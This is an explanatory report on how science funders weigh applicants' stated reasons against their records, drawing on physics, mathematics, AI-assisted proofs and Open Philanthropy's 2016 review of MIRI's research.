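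The agencies' written criteria put reasons first. DOE, the only one of the three that ranks its criteria, puts the team third. It asks about past performance only when a grant comes up for renewal, and it then also sends reviewers a list of the previous grant's publications and other products (DOE, 2025). This fits the case for relying on reasons at the start and giving results more weight later. But results can matter at the start too, because new applicants list up to ten related publications, and reviewers can hardly judge their qualifications without looking at them.

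None of the four funders includes in its criteria what would show that the applicant had chosen the wrong problem, which is the last part of a stated motivation. DOE comes closest by asking whether applicants recognise significant potential problems and have considered alternative strategies, but that question is about the method.

### How the agencies decide

At DOE, at least three experts evaluate each particle physics proposal, and panel members then rank the proposals they have read. Programme managers make the final choice using the reviews, the rankings and other considerations such as programme balance. DOE planned its latest panels for November 2026 and has since opened a successor call that merges high energy and nuclear physics into one area.

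Reviewers must also judge each proposal against the priorities that P5, a committee of physicists, set for the whole field in 2023. This gives them something to check, but it also means the committee has already done part of the reasoning about which problems matter. An applicant who disagrees with the committee's choices has to persuade reviewers who have been told to judge proposals by them.

NSF says it particularly wants projects that challenge prevailing paradigms, and it names string theory among the subjects it funds. Three or more outside experts and an NSF programme officer review most proposals. But NSF expects every proposal to advance at least one of its "measures of success", which include publications, data sets, patents, new techniques and the number of students supported. Theorists will usually meet this requirement by promising papers.

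In February 2025, 25 universities submitted 21 proposals covering 269 staff to STFC's latest round. The physicist Claudia de Rham (2026) quoted some of the referees in *Update on the 2025 PPTheory opportunity*, a rare look at what reviewers wrote. Of the six remarks she chose on string theory, three were mainly about the people. One referee called the researchers "well-known experts in their fields with established track records". Another remark praised the great potential for fundamental progress but gave no detail. Remarks on phenomenology, the branch of theory closest to experiments, were more often about things other physicists could check, such as reaching unprecedented precision or building tools that would become standard. De Rham chose these quotations for a talk defending the theory budget, so they are not a fair sample.

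The page limits may have led referees to rely more on reputation. UKRI allowed half a page per researcher for the scientific case in each area, with a minimum of one page. A group of five string theorists therefore had two and a half pages to justify four years of work, though it could add a short overview and a case for each staff post. DOE would have allowed the same five people 45 pages.

After the outside reviews, a panel met for two days in June 2025 to rank the proposals. Blair (2025), in *Particle Physics Theory Town Hall*, reported that the panel was also balancing five areas: cosmology, string theory, quantum field theory, phenomenology and lattice calculations. String theorists were therefore competing partly for their field's share, not only on each project's merits. The government's spending review then delayed the results for months, and STFC cut the grants by 30%. Dougherty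 (2026), in *Community update from STFC Executive Chair, Michele Dougherty*, apologised for the delay and promised money for extra postdoctoral posts, which would go to groups in the order the panel had ranked them. Outsiders can't check whether highly ranked proposals later did better, because STFC (2026) does not publish the scores.

FQxI is much smaller than NSF. According to FQxI's *How we make a difference*, it has awarded over $29 million since its founding in 2006, while NSF expects to award $180 million under its current physics call alone. FQxI looks for rigorous work that is too speculative for the agencies, and it says that a good candidate for one of its grants will generally be a poor candidate for NSF or DOE. Its reviewers multiply the chance of success by the importance of success, so an unlikely project can win if its success would matter enough. FQxI usually pays for only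 15% to 40% of a researcher's time, because it worries that working full-time on unconventional questions could keep someone from getting tenure. One project it helped fund used XENONnT, a detector for rare particle events, to tighten the limits on theories that physicists long treated as philosophy, in which quantum states collapse by themselves.

### The dispute over string theory

String theory holds that the elementary particles are tiny vibrating strings. It includes gravity, which the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and the other forces, leaves out. In most versions, the strings could be detected directly only at about a million billion times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the world's most powerful particle accelerator. Physicists have worked on the theory intensively since 1984 without a confirmed prediction.

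Lee Smolin, a physicist who worked on a rival approach to quantum gravity, argued in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that string theorists had come to dominate hiring and funding in the US on promise alone. He wanted universities and funders to support several rival programmes until experiments favoured one. String theory seems to allow about 10^500 worlds, each with its own particles and forces, and Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argued in *Not Even Wrong* (2006) that a theory so flexible predicts nothing. He also doubted that referees in the area could tell good work from bad. He cited Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, French television presenters whose papers on the origin of the universe passed peer review at several journals before other physicists called them meaningless. Publication may therefore be a weak measure of good work in this area.

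In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), Richard Dawid, a philosopher with a doctorate in physics, defended string theorists' confidence in their theory. He argued that three kinds of evidence can support a theory before anyone tests its predictions.

Physicists have searched hard for another theory that unifies all the forces and have not found a satisfactory one. Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger (2015) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that, under certain assumptions, failing to find an alternative makes the known theory more probable because it suggests that few alternatives exist.

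Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that only one satisfactory theory exists and a 50% chance that there are five, each equally likely to be the true one. The theory physicists already have then has a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% chance of being true. Now suppose they search for alternatives, and that if there were five theories, a thorough search would have a 25% chance of finding none of the other four. If they find none, the probability that only one theory exists rises to 80%, and the probability that their theory is true rises to 84%. But if hardly anyone looked, so that the search would find nothing 90% of the time even with five theories, the probability that their theory is true rises only to 62%.

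The argument is therefore only as good as the search for alternatives, and Smolin complained that too few people had jobs in which they could look for them. If a funder pays mostly string theorists and then cites the lack of rivals, its own past decisions are partly responsible for that lack. The argument also depends on the starting chance that only one theory exists. If that chance is 5%, the thorough search raises the probability of the existing theory only from 0.24 to 0.34. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that past scientists regularly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, which is a reason to set the starting chance low.

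String theory has been unexpectedly coherent, in that physicists have used it to solve problems they did not set out to solve. They first developed it around 1970 to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. In 1974 they realised that it contained a particle with the properties of the graviton, the expected carrier of gravity. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used it to count the internal states of certain idealised black holes and got the same entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had found by other means. The agreement is impressive, but it is between two calculations, because nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. Some of the coherence may also come from mathematics that a rival theory would share.

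One of Dawid's three arguments for trusting an untested theory is that other theories in the same tradition have succeeded. Several physicists proposed the Higgs mechanism in 1964, largely for reasons of mathematical consistency, and experimenters found the particle in 2012. Dawid infers that theories with few alternatives and unexpected coherence tend to succeed. The strength of this inference depends on which theories count as similar. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that united three of the four forces and implied that protons decay. In the 1980s experimenters looked for the decay at the predicted rate and ruled out the simplest version. Dawid could reply that the theory always had rivals, but then somebody has to judge, for each theory and without knowing the outcome, how few alternatives it had and how unexpected its coherence was. Nobody has done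 that for a full list of theories.

Many critics accept these arguments as reasons to work on a theory but not as reasons to believe it. Carlo Rovelli, another physicist who works on a rival to string theory, argued in *The Dangers of Non-Empirical Confirmation* (2016) that scientists are right to use such arguments to choose what to work on, but that calling them confirmation encourages people to believe untested theories. The philosopher Frank Cabrera has likewise argued that Dawid's arguments are better read as reasons to pursue a theory than to accept it.

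This reply makes Dawid's arguments more useful to funders, who need only a reason to pursue a theory. The arguments still don't show how to divide the money. If string theory has no good rivals, that is a reason to work on string theory, but also to pay a few people to look for rivals, since a first serious alternative would be very valuable.

### Naturalness and the particles that did not appear

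Many theorists expected the LHC to find new particles with masses not far above the Higgs boson's because of an argument called naturalness. In quantum theory, other particles contribute to the Higgs boson's mass. The top quark contributes the most, changing the square of the mass by roughly (Λ/4)², where Λ is the energy up to which the Standard Model remains correct.

The Higgs boson's measured mass is about 125 GeV, where one GeV is a unit of energy close to the mass of a proton. If the Standard Model fails at 1,000 GeV, the quantum correction to the square of the mass is about four times the measured value, which needs no special explanation. If it fails at 10,000 GeV, the correction is about 400 times the measured value, so something has to cancel it to one part in 400. If the model holds up to the energies where gravity becomes strong, about 10^19 GeV, the cancellation has to be accurate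 to about one part in 10^32. Theorists called such a coincidence unnatural and expected new particles to cancel the correction instead. The most popular candidates came from supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner. In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice used this argument to set upper limits on the partners' masses, based on how much cancellation a physicist was willing to accept.

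The naturalness argument for supersymmetry gave reviewers everything they could want from a stated motivation, including a prediction that could fail, and the prediction did fail. By the 2020s, experimenters at the LHC had ruled out a partner of the gluon lighter than about 2,000 GeV in the simplest models, well above where most theorists had hoped to find it. In *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era* (2017), Giudice himself accepted that the field needed new ideas.

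A careful reviewer could, to some extent, have seen the weakness in the naturalness argument in advance. Calling a cancellation unlikely assumes that some numbers are more probable than others, and nobody knows how probable different values of nature's constants are. The argument that the LHC would find either the Higgs boson or something in its place needed no such assumption. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker calculated from the theory's own equations that without a Higgs boson lighter than about 1,000 GeV, certain particles would interact so strongly at that energy that new effects would have to appear. That conclusion held up. Both arguments were clear, and written reasons let a reviewer find the extra assumption in the naturalness argument.

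The history of naturalness would have been less help to a reviewer in 1990, who could have cited a success or a failure. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used similar reasoning to estimate the mass of the charm quark shortly before experimenters discovered the particle. But the same reasoning gives an estimate of the energy of empty space that is wrong by an enormous factor.

### Bell's theorem

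John Bell had equally clear reasons, and good ones, but for years few physicists cared. He worked on particle physics at CERN and studied the foundations of quantum mechanics on the side. Einstein had suspected that quantum mechanics was incomplete and that particles carry hidden properties that fix the results of measurements. Most physicists thought the mathematician John von Neumann had proved in 1932 that such properties were impossible. Bell saw that the proof relied on an unreasonable assumption, and that David Bohm had built a hidden-property theory in 1952. In Bohm's theory, a measurement in one place instantly affects a particle elsewhere. Bell proved in 1964 that every hidden-property theory that matches quantum mechanics must have such instant effects.

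The version that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969 takes only a few lines. Two distant experimenters each receive one particle of a pair. One chooses between measurements A and A′, the other between B and B′, and every result is +1 or −1. If the particles carry all four answers with them and neither choice affects the other side, each pair has a definite value of

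A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is always +2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2 and its average can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, so an experiment can decide between them.

Bell published in a new journal that closed after a few years, and his paper was rarely cited at first. Clauser and Stuart Freedman ran the first test of Bell's theorem in 1972, and their results agreed with quantum mechanics, but Clauser still couldn't get a professorship. When the French physicist Alain Aspect visited Bell in 1975 to propose a better experiment, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent job. Bell died in 1990, a year before Artur Ekert based a method of secret communication on the theorem. In 2022 Clauser, Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for their experiments.

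Bell's case counts against judging work by its citations and against judging it by its stated reasons. Judged by citations, the theorem would have earned almost no credit in the late 1960s. Reviewers who read his reasons could have checked every step of the proof and still turned him down, because most physicists thought questions about the meaning of quantum mechanics were settled or belonged to philosophy. They would have been wrong about the theorem's importance, and clear writing doesn't protect an applicant from that mistake. Like the philosophers' examples of promising ideas, Bell's case is also one that people remember because it succeeded.

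### Five hundred papers about a fluctuation

In December 2015 physicists at the LHC's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 GeV. A new particle could have produced the excess. According to the published ATLAS analysis, chance alone would give an excess that large at that energy about once in 20,000 tries. But the physicists had looked at many energies, and the chance of a similar excess somewhere in the data was about one in 50.

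Theorists started posting explanations within hours. They had written about 500 papers on the excess by August 2016, when the two teams announced that it had disappeared in a much larger dataset. The most popular papers had over 300 citations each, a number few papers in particle theory ever reach.

Most of the theorists had a sensible reason to write their papers. A paper took a few weeks, a new particle would have been the biggest discovery in decades, and two experiments had seen hints of one at about the same mass. Those reasons were easy to state, so this episode doesn't show that a funder who scored reasons would have done better in December 2015. It does show that paper and citation counts can be bad measures of value, because here they reflected how many people were working on the same question at once. A funder who ranked theorists by their output in 2016 would have put some of them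 near the top for explaining a particle that does not exist. Their papers would also have met NSF's present requirement, since publications are the first item on its list of measures of success.

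## How do funders of mathematics judge importance when proof settles only correctness?

Mathematicians can learn whether a result is correct without new experimental equipment, but they still have to choose which true statements are worth proving. In 1816 a friend urged Carl Friedrich Gauss to compete for a prize for proving Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Gauss declined, replying that the theorem interested him little as an isolated statement because he could easily write down many others that nobody could prove or refute.

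### What four funders ask

NSF expects to spend about $200 million on 400 to 600 mathematics awards under its current call, or roughly $330,000 to $500,000 each on average. NSF's *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs* (2026) applies the same two criteria as in physics, neither of which directly covers past theorems. But under NSF's general rules, reviewers have long had to consider how well qualified the applicant is, and recent grant holders have had to report what came of their last award. Under an older NSF guide, reviewers also had to consider how applicants "will know if they succeed". Mathematicians can answer that easily, because a finished proof counts as success even when the problem was a poor choice.

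The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds most British mathematics, has also given more weight to the case for the proposed work than to the applicant's record. According to the University of Bath, from March 2020 EPSRC ranked quality first, importance second and the applicant below both. Applicants for its *Mathematical sciences small grants*, worth up to £100,000 for up to a year, get three pages for their aims and plan and 1,000 words for their own experience. They may cite only the past contributions that best show they can do the work.

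At least two panel members read each application for these grants, and the panel sorts the applications into three tiers. EPSRC funds the top tier first and may then choose partly at random within the middle tier until the money runs out, which is an unusual admission that experts can rank proposals only so finely. Small grants took only about £2.3 million of the roughly £25.5 million that EPSRC awarded in mathematics in 2025–26, according to figures that Harman (2026) gave university heads of mathematics in *EPSRC update*.

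Pure mathematicians find it harder to show importance in the sense EPSRC has used. In its previous application system, EPSRC asked reviewers how the work would help other disciplines, British society and the economy, much like Weinberg's external questions. Harman's favourite example is Terry Lyons's theory of rough paths, which extends calculus to very irregular streams of data. Lyons developed it from the 1990s on, and it has since contributed to software for detecting sepsis in intensive care, a use nobody could have named in the original proposal. NSF acknowledges that the practical uses of the mathematics it funded were not apparent at the time of discovery. Reviewers of pure mathematics therefore have to judge importance mostly within mathematics.

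Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) gives the applicant's record much more weight. Under NSERC's *Discovery Grants peer review manual 2025-26*, reviewers weigh equally the excellence of the researcher, the merit of the proposal, and the training of students and other staff. They base their ratings on what the applicant has achieved in the past six years, so a strong case for a problem can't easily make up for a thin record. They must judge how the work influenced other people without using journal impact factors or citation indices.

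NSERC also funds programmes of research with long-term goals, usually for five years, and lets grant holders change topic within its fields. Applicants may be working on different problems next year, so reviewers can treat the written case partly as evidence of how well an applicant chooses them.

Each NSERC reviewer rates each criterion on a six-step scale, and the median becomes the rating. If two of five reviewers rate a strange proposal Exceptional, the top step, and three rate it Moderate, the second lowest, its rating is Moderate. NSERC warns reviewers against excessive caution, but the median does not reflect a minority's enthusiasm, which a hits-based funder would want to know about.

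The Simons Foundation, a private American funder, gives most weight to the person in some schemes and to the reasons for the work in others. Universities nominate Simons Investigators, whose five-year support isn't tied to one project. The foundation has chosen Simons Fellows, who get a longer sabbatical, based on their work over the previous five years and the likely effect of the leave. Applicants for Simons Collaborations, which support large teams for several years, must argue that a recent development has opened up a topic of fundamental importance.

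### How mathematicians argue that a problem matters

G. H. Hardy, an English number theorist, gave the best-known account of mathematical importance in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He held that a theorem is serious when it connects significant ideas, and that an idea is significant when it connects naturally to many other mathematical ideas. His example of an unserious fact was that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). Anyone can check this, but it depends on writing numbers in base ten and leads to no further mathematics. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is almost as short, yet much of number theory is about how those primes are distributed.

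A reviewer can apply Hardy's test before anyone has a proof, because the test concerns what the statement connects to. Hardy was a worse judge of usefulness than of importance. He wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory, and within four decades cryptographers were basing codes on it.

Mathematicians can sometimes go further and prove that a problem is connected to others. Hundreds of theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the primes are spread, so a proof of the hypothesis would establish them all. Fermat's last theorem gained such a connection only in the 1980s. In 1984 Gerhard Frey suggested that any counterexample to it would give an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, that violated a central conjecture about all such curves. Ken Ribet proved this in 1986. Gauss's objection no longer applied, and Andrew Wiles, who had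 wanted to prove the theorem since childhood, began work on a proof, which he completed in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor.

A reviewer in 1986 could have checked every step of Ribet's argument. Physicists and alignment researchers can rarely offer an argument that can be checked this way for the link between their problem and their goal. But Ribet's proof only carried importance from one statement to another, and somebody still had to judge that the conjecture about elliptic curves mattered.

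In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, listed more than twenty things the phrase could mean, including solving a major problem, building a theory, explaining well and having good taste in goals. He declined to rank them. He argued that good work of one kind tends to lead to good work of other kinds, and illustrated this with a question that Paul Erdős and Pál Turán raised in 1936. They asked whether a set that contains some fixed share of all whole numbers, however small, must contain evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29, of every length.

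Mathematicians in the 1930s cared about the problem partly because a strong enough answer would cover the primes. Klaus Roth settled runs of three in 1953, and Endre Szemerédi settled every length in 1975. Hillel Furstenberg and Timothy Gowers later found quite different proofs that opened new areas. Szemerédi's theorem doesn't apply directly to the primes, whose share of the whole numbers shrinks towards zero, but Ben Green and Terence Tao found a way to use it on them in 2004. The 1930s mathematicians had a good reason to work on the problem, but it took 68 years to lead to a result about the primes.

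### Credit for ideas that nobody has proved

Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist, and Frank Quinn, a topologist, wanted mathematicians to be stricter about rewarding ideas ahead of proofs. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), they compared speculative mathematics with theoretical physics and rigorous proof with experiment. They accepted speculation, but feared that if someone gets full credit for a result after only outlining a proof, nobody has a reason to do the hard work of proving it. They feared that younger researchers then can't tell which parts to rely on, and the subject stalls. Jaffe and Quinn proposed that mathematicians clearly label unproved work and reserve a major share of the credit for whoever supplies the proof.

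One of their examples was William Thurston, who had announced a sweeping theorem about three-dimensional spaces and never published a full proof. Thurston answered in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). As a young man he had proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers, and within a few years most other people had left the subject. He blamed this partly on his papers, which assumed a background few readers had. So when he worked on three-dimensional geometry, he spent his time on lectures, notes and students, and left many theorems for others to prove. He received less credit, and the subject grew. He concluded that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that the profession gives too little credit for much of the work that does so.

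Most mathematicians disliked Jaffe and Quinn's proposal, as *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes. Michael Atiyah, one of the most eminent, accepted much of the detail but found the tone authoritarian. Jaffe and Quinn's worry about incentives still has some support. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that he had already left academia for a start-up when he announced his best theorem, in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He knew he would be too busy to write out the proof and hoped that some younger mathematician would do it. He later decided that by claiming the theorem he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

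That is one man's explanation of why nobody took up a theorem, and it concerns a claimed result. An applicant who explains why a problem matters leaves everyone free to prove the theorem, so Jaffe and Quinn's objection applies much less to stated motivations than to announcements. A funder can also pay one person to state a programme and another to prove it. Mathematicians find this harder because their profession gives most of the credit to whoever comes first.

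### Three programmes stated before their proofs

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert set out to put mathematics on a secure footing. Careless reasoning about infinite sets had led to contradictions. Bertrand Russell, for instance, had asked whether the set of all sets that do not contain themselves contains itself, and either answer leads to a contradiction. Some mathematicians wanted to give up large parts of the subject. Hilbert wanted to keep all of it by writing mathematics as a formal system, with fixed axioms and rules, in which every proof is a finite string of symbols. He would then show, using only elementary reasoning about finite strings, that no proof ends in a contradiction. Hilbert gave a complete motivation for this plan, and he stated it clearly enough that Kurt Gödel could prove it would not work.

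Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of arithmetic can leave a true statement without a proof. He gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about whole numbers. He could then construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system contained a proof of G, it would also contain a proof that such a proof exists, because arithmetic can check a finished proof. The system would then prove both G and its negation. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true.

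One can write out the argument from consistency to G inside the system itself. If the system could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system can't do. Elementary reasoning about finite strings seems to fit inside ordinary arithmetic, so it can't prove arithmetic consistent either. Gödel at first left open whether the methods Hilbert allowed might go beyond any one system, but most logicians came to think Hilbert's programme was impossible as stated.

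Hilbert's program failed but still led to important mathematics. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent by adding one principle that goes beyond arithmetic, and his proof gave proof theory its central method. The same year, Alan Turing answered Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure can decide every mathematical statement, inventing a theoretical computer for his proof. Today's proof-checking programs also depend on Hilbert's idea of a proof as a finite string that one can verify without understanding it.

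Robert Langlands was thirty and not yet famous when he wrote to André Weil, a leading number theorist, in January 1967. He invited Weil to read his seventeen handwritten pages as pure speculation, and added that otherwise "I am sure you have a waste basket handy". The letter concerned a very old question, how many solutions an equation has when one keeps only remainders after dividing by a prime p. For x² + 1 = 0 the pattern is simple. Apart from p = 2, there are two solutions when p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and none otherwise. For x³ − x − 1 = 0 no such rule about remainders exists, but a pattern appears in an unexpected place. Multiply out

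q × (1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)… × (1 − q²³)(1 − q⁴⁶)(1 − q⁶⁹)… = q − q² − q³ + q⁶ + q⁸ − …

and the number of solutions for each prime p is 1 plus the coefficient of q to the power p.

| Prime p | Coefficient of q to the power p | Solutions of x³ − x − 1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 59 | 2 | 3 |

The product is an example of an automorphic form, a function with many hidden symmetries. Mathematicians already understood isolated cases like this one. Langlands conjectured that automorphic forms supply the pattern for a vast class of equations, and that different kinds of forms are related in ways he specified. Weil had the letter typed, and copies circulated. Experts could test the conjectures against settled cases, a kind of evidence that few proposals outside mathematics can offer. Langlands had also reached the conjectures through strong results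 of his own. Mathematicians were still proving large parts of the programme more than half a century later. It includes the conjecture that Wiles needed for Fermat's last theorem.

In 1984 Alexander Grothendieck applied for a post at the CNRS, the French national research agency. He had rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1960s and won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, but had then largely withdrawn from the profession. His application included *Esquisse d'un programme* ("Sketch of a Programme"). One idea in it involved what he called children's drawings, which are dots and lines on a surface. Each drawing corresponds to an equation whose coefficients are algebraic numbers, such as √2, so he hoped to study the symmetries of those numbers by looking at how those symmetries rearrange the drawings.

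The CNRS gave Grothendieck a post, which he held until he retired in 1988. The decision was awkward, partly because he had told the agency which of the usual duties he would refuse. Photocopies of the *Esquisse* circulated for years before it appeared in print in 1997. Other mathematicians proved some of its conjectures in the 1990s. Logicians, working mostly independently, developed something very close to the "tame topology" he had called for, and number theorists later used it to settle major questions. The *Esquisse* has no timetable and contains little that would have shown Grothendieck he had chosen badly. The CNRS was considering both his reasons and one of the best records in twentieth-century mathematics, so we can't tell from the decision how much his reasons counted.

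All three programmes are famous because something came of them, so they can't show on their own whether clear reasons predict success. That also depends on how common clear reasons were among the programmes that everyone has forgotten. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposed programmes turn out to be great, and that nine of those ten had clear reasons. If half of the other 990 had clear reasons too, a clear proposal has a 9 in 504 chance of greatness, or about 1.8%, compared with 1% for all proposals. If nine-tenths of the others did, the chance is 9 in 900, which is also 1%, and clarity doesn't help a funder choose. A fairer sample would be every mathematics application that the CNRS received in 1984, scored for clarity by readers who don't know what happened next.

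Bad reasons sometimes lead to good mathematics. In the 1870s and 1880s Peter Guthrie Tait compiled tables of knots because his friend William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, believed that atoms were knotted whirls in the ether. The ether does not exist, but Tait's tables helped to found knot theory.

### When AI supplies the proofs

Until recently, a hard theorem was both a result and good evidence about the person who proved it. In 2026 AI systems changed that. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an AI system disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of Erdős in May, and that OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September and hundreds more proofs in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI system, Claude.

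The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Checking a major proof usually takes months, but the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed this one the next day (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Understanding it is taking longer. "We don't even know why the theorem is true," said the mathematician Kevin Buzzard (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Within days Alpöge's colleagues, also using Claude, had cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, and others had begun writing explanations of it.

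Proofs are easier to check than ever, but a correct proof still shows little about a result's importance. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that mathematicians could once leave their goals unstated because solving hard problems usually also produced new techniques, trained students and deepened understanding. Solved problems could therefore serve as a proxy for the rest. He expects these goals to separate once AI systems can pursue one without the others. He therefore divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting the community to accept it, and working it into the standard theory. He thinks the last stage is the slowest and most valuable, but that the profession has rewarded the first.

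The history of equations of the fifth degree illustrates Tao's point. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula using roots can solve them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that mathematicians have almost forgotten Abel's proof, while Évariste Galois's way of thinking about the question transformed algebra.

Theorems are becoming a less reliable guide for funders to what an applicant will do next. Tao describes a test in which four publicly available AI systems tried ten new research-level problems, and expert referees accepted at least one solution for each of seven problems. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. If a list of theorems partly reflects an applicant's computing budget, mathematics becomes somewhat less like the settled field in the earlier model and more like the pre-paradigmatic one, where reasons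 deserve more weight. AI also makes some reasons easier to check. According to McBurnett, within ten days of Alpöge's announcement the company Axiom had extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, conditional on three published theorems. Reviewers may soon be able to find out what a conjecture would lead to before funding it.

Mathematicians disagree about whether people will keep choosing the problems. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for the Netherlands, argue that imagination is now the main limit on progress and that people must keep responsibility for judging what a result is worth. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, predicted at the end of his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics,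 including at proposing conjectures and definitions. If he is right, funders will still have to judge the reasons offered for research, including some that no person thought of.

In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard and concluded, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), that the relative merits of different kinds of work are changing fast and that academic incentives must change too. They asked for credit for people who join large collaborations, support for shared libraries of formal mathematics, and funding priority for students and early-career researchers. These changes would move credit away from being first to prove a theorem, but they would not have funders score stated motivations.

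Funders have so far responded to AI mostly with money and tools. In October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced $15 million to help mathematicians adapt to it. EPSRC bars its assessors from using generative AI, even to check spelling. NSF's mathematics call, posted on 17 August, encourages applicants to use AI and to build formal libraries where that suits the research. The call still lists publications first among its measures of success, and they are probably what AI can now multiply most easily.

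## How did Open Philanthropy judge the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2016?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, then run by Holden Karnofsky, gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $500,000 despite doubts about its research. It had considered separately whether MIRI was working on the right problems and whether it was making progress on them. It published its reasoning and most of the reviews, and disclosed the larger sum it had decided against.

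Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in 2017. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mostly wrote and organised events about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to research in agent foundations. It had a budget of about $2 million a year and worked outside academia. Open Philanthropy could find few people clearly qualified to assess its research.

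### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy the five papers or results it considered its most noteworthy from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to learn what the next person MIRI hired might contribute. Four were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

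Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Two of them read each of the four written papers. An outside group of seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed the same papers. The last result, logical induction, was confidential and had not yet been written up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Finally, the advisers and the funder's staff met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the work.

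The advisers knew the subject well, but they weren't neutral. As MIRI (2016) pointed out, all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed a different research agenda from MIRI's.

Outside reviewers mostly answered questions about how new the results were, how hard they would be for someone else to derive, and how much they explained about good reasoning with limited computation. Advisers also answered questions about reasons, judging whether the obstacle MIRI was working on was real and, assuming it was, how far the paper went towards removing it. The advisers, rather than MIRI, had to describe how the work might turn out to be irrelevant, which comes close to the part of a stated motivation that the physics funders leave out.

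### The verdicts

The advisers mostly did not think solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for making advanced AI safe. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy said its low opinion of the agenda's potential was particularly tentative.

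Open Philanthropy was less hesitant in judging MIRI's progress. Reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy estimated that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially faster. The comparison covered only the five results, and Open Philanthropy had steered MIRI towards newer staff.

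One paper did much better than the rest. It was about a program that must prove a new version of itself is safe before installing it. The new version will also check proofs, so the old one has to trust a reasoner much like itself, which Gödel's theorem makes difficult. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a partial solution, in which a program that can check n generations of successors can approve one that can check n − 1. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisers praised the paper, but it didn't persuade them that the problem mattered, because they doubted that real AI systems would reason by proving theorems.

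*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* studies how to learn from answers that arrive very late. Its two outside reviewers were both critical but disagreed about how hard the results were to get. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in MIRI's published proof. MIRI then posted clarifications.

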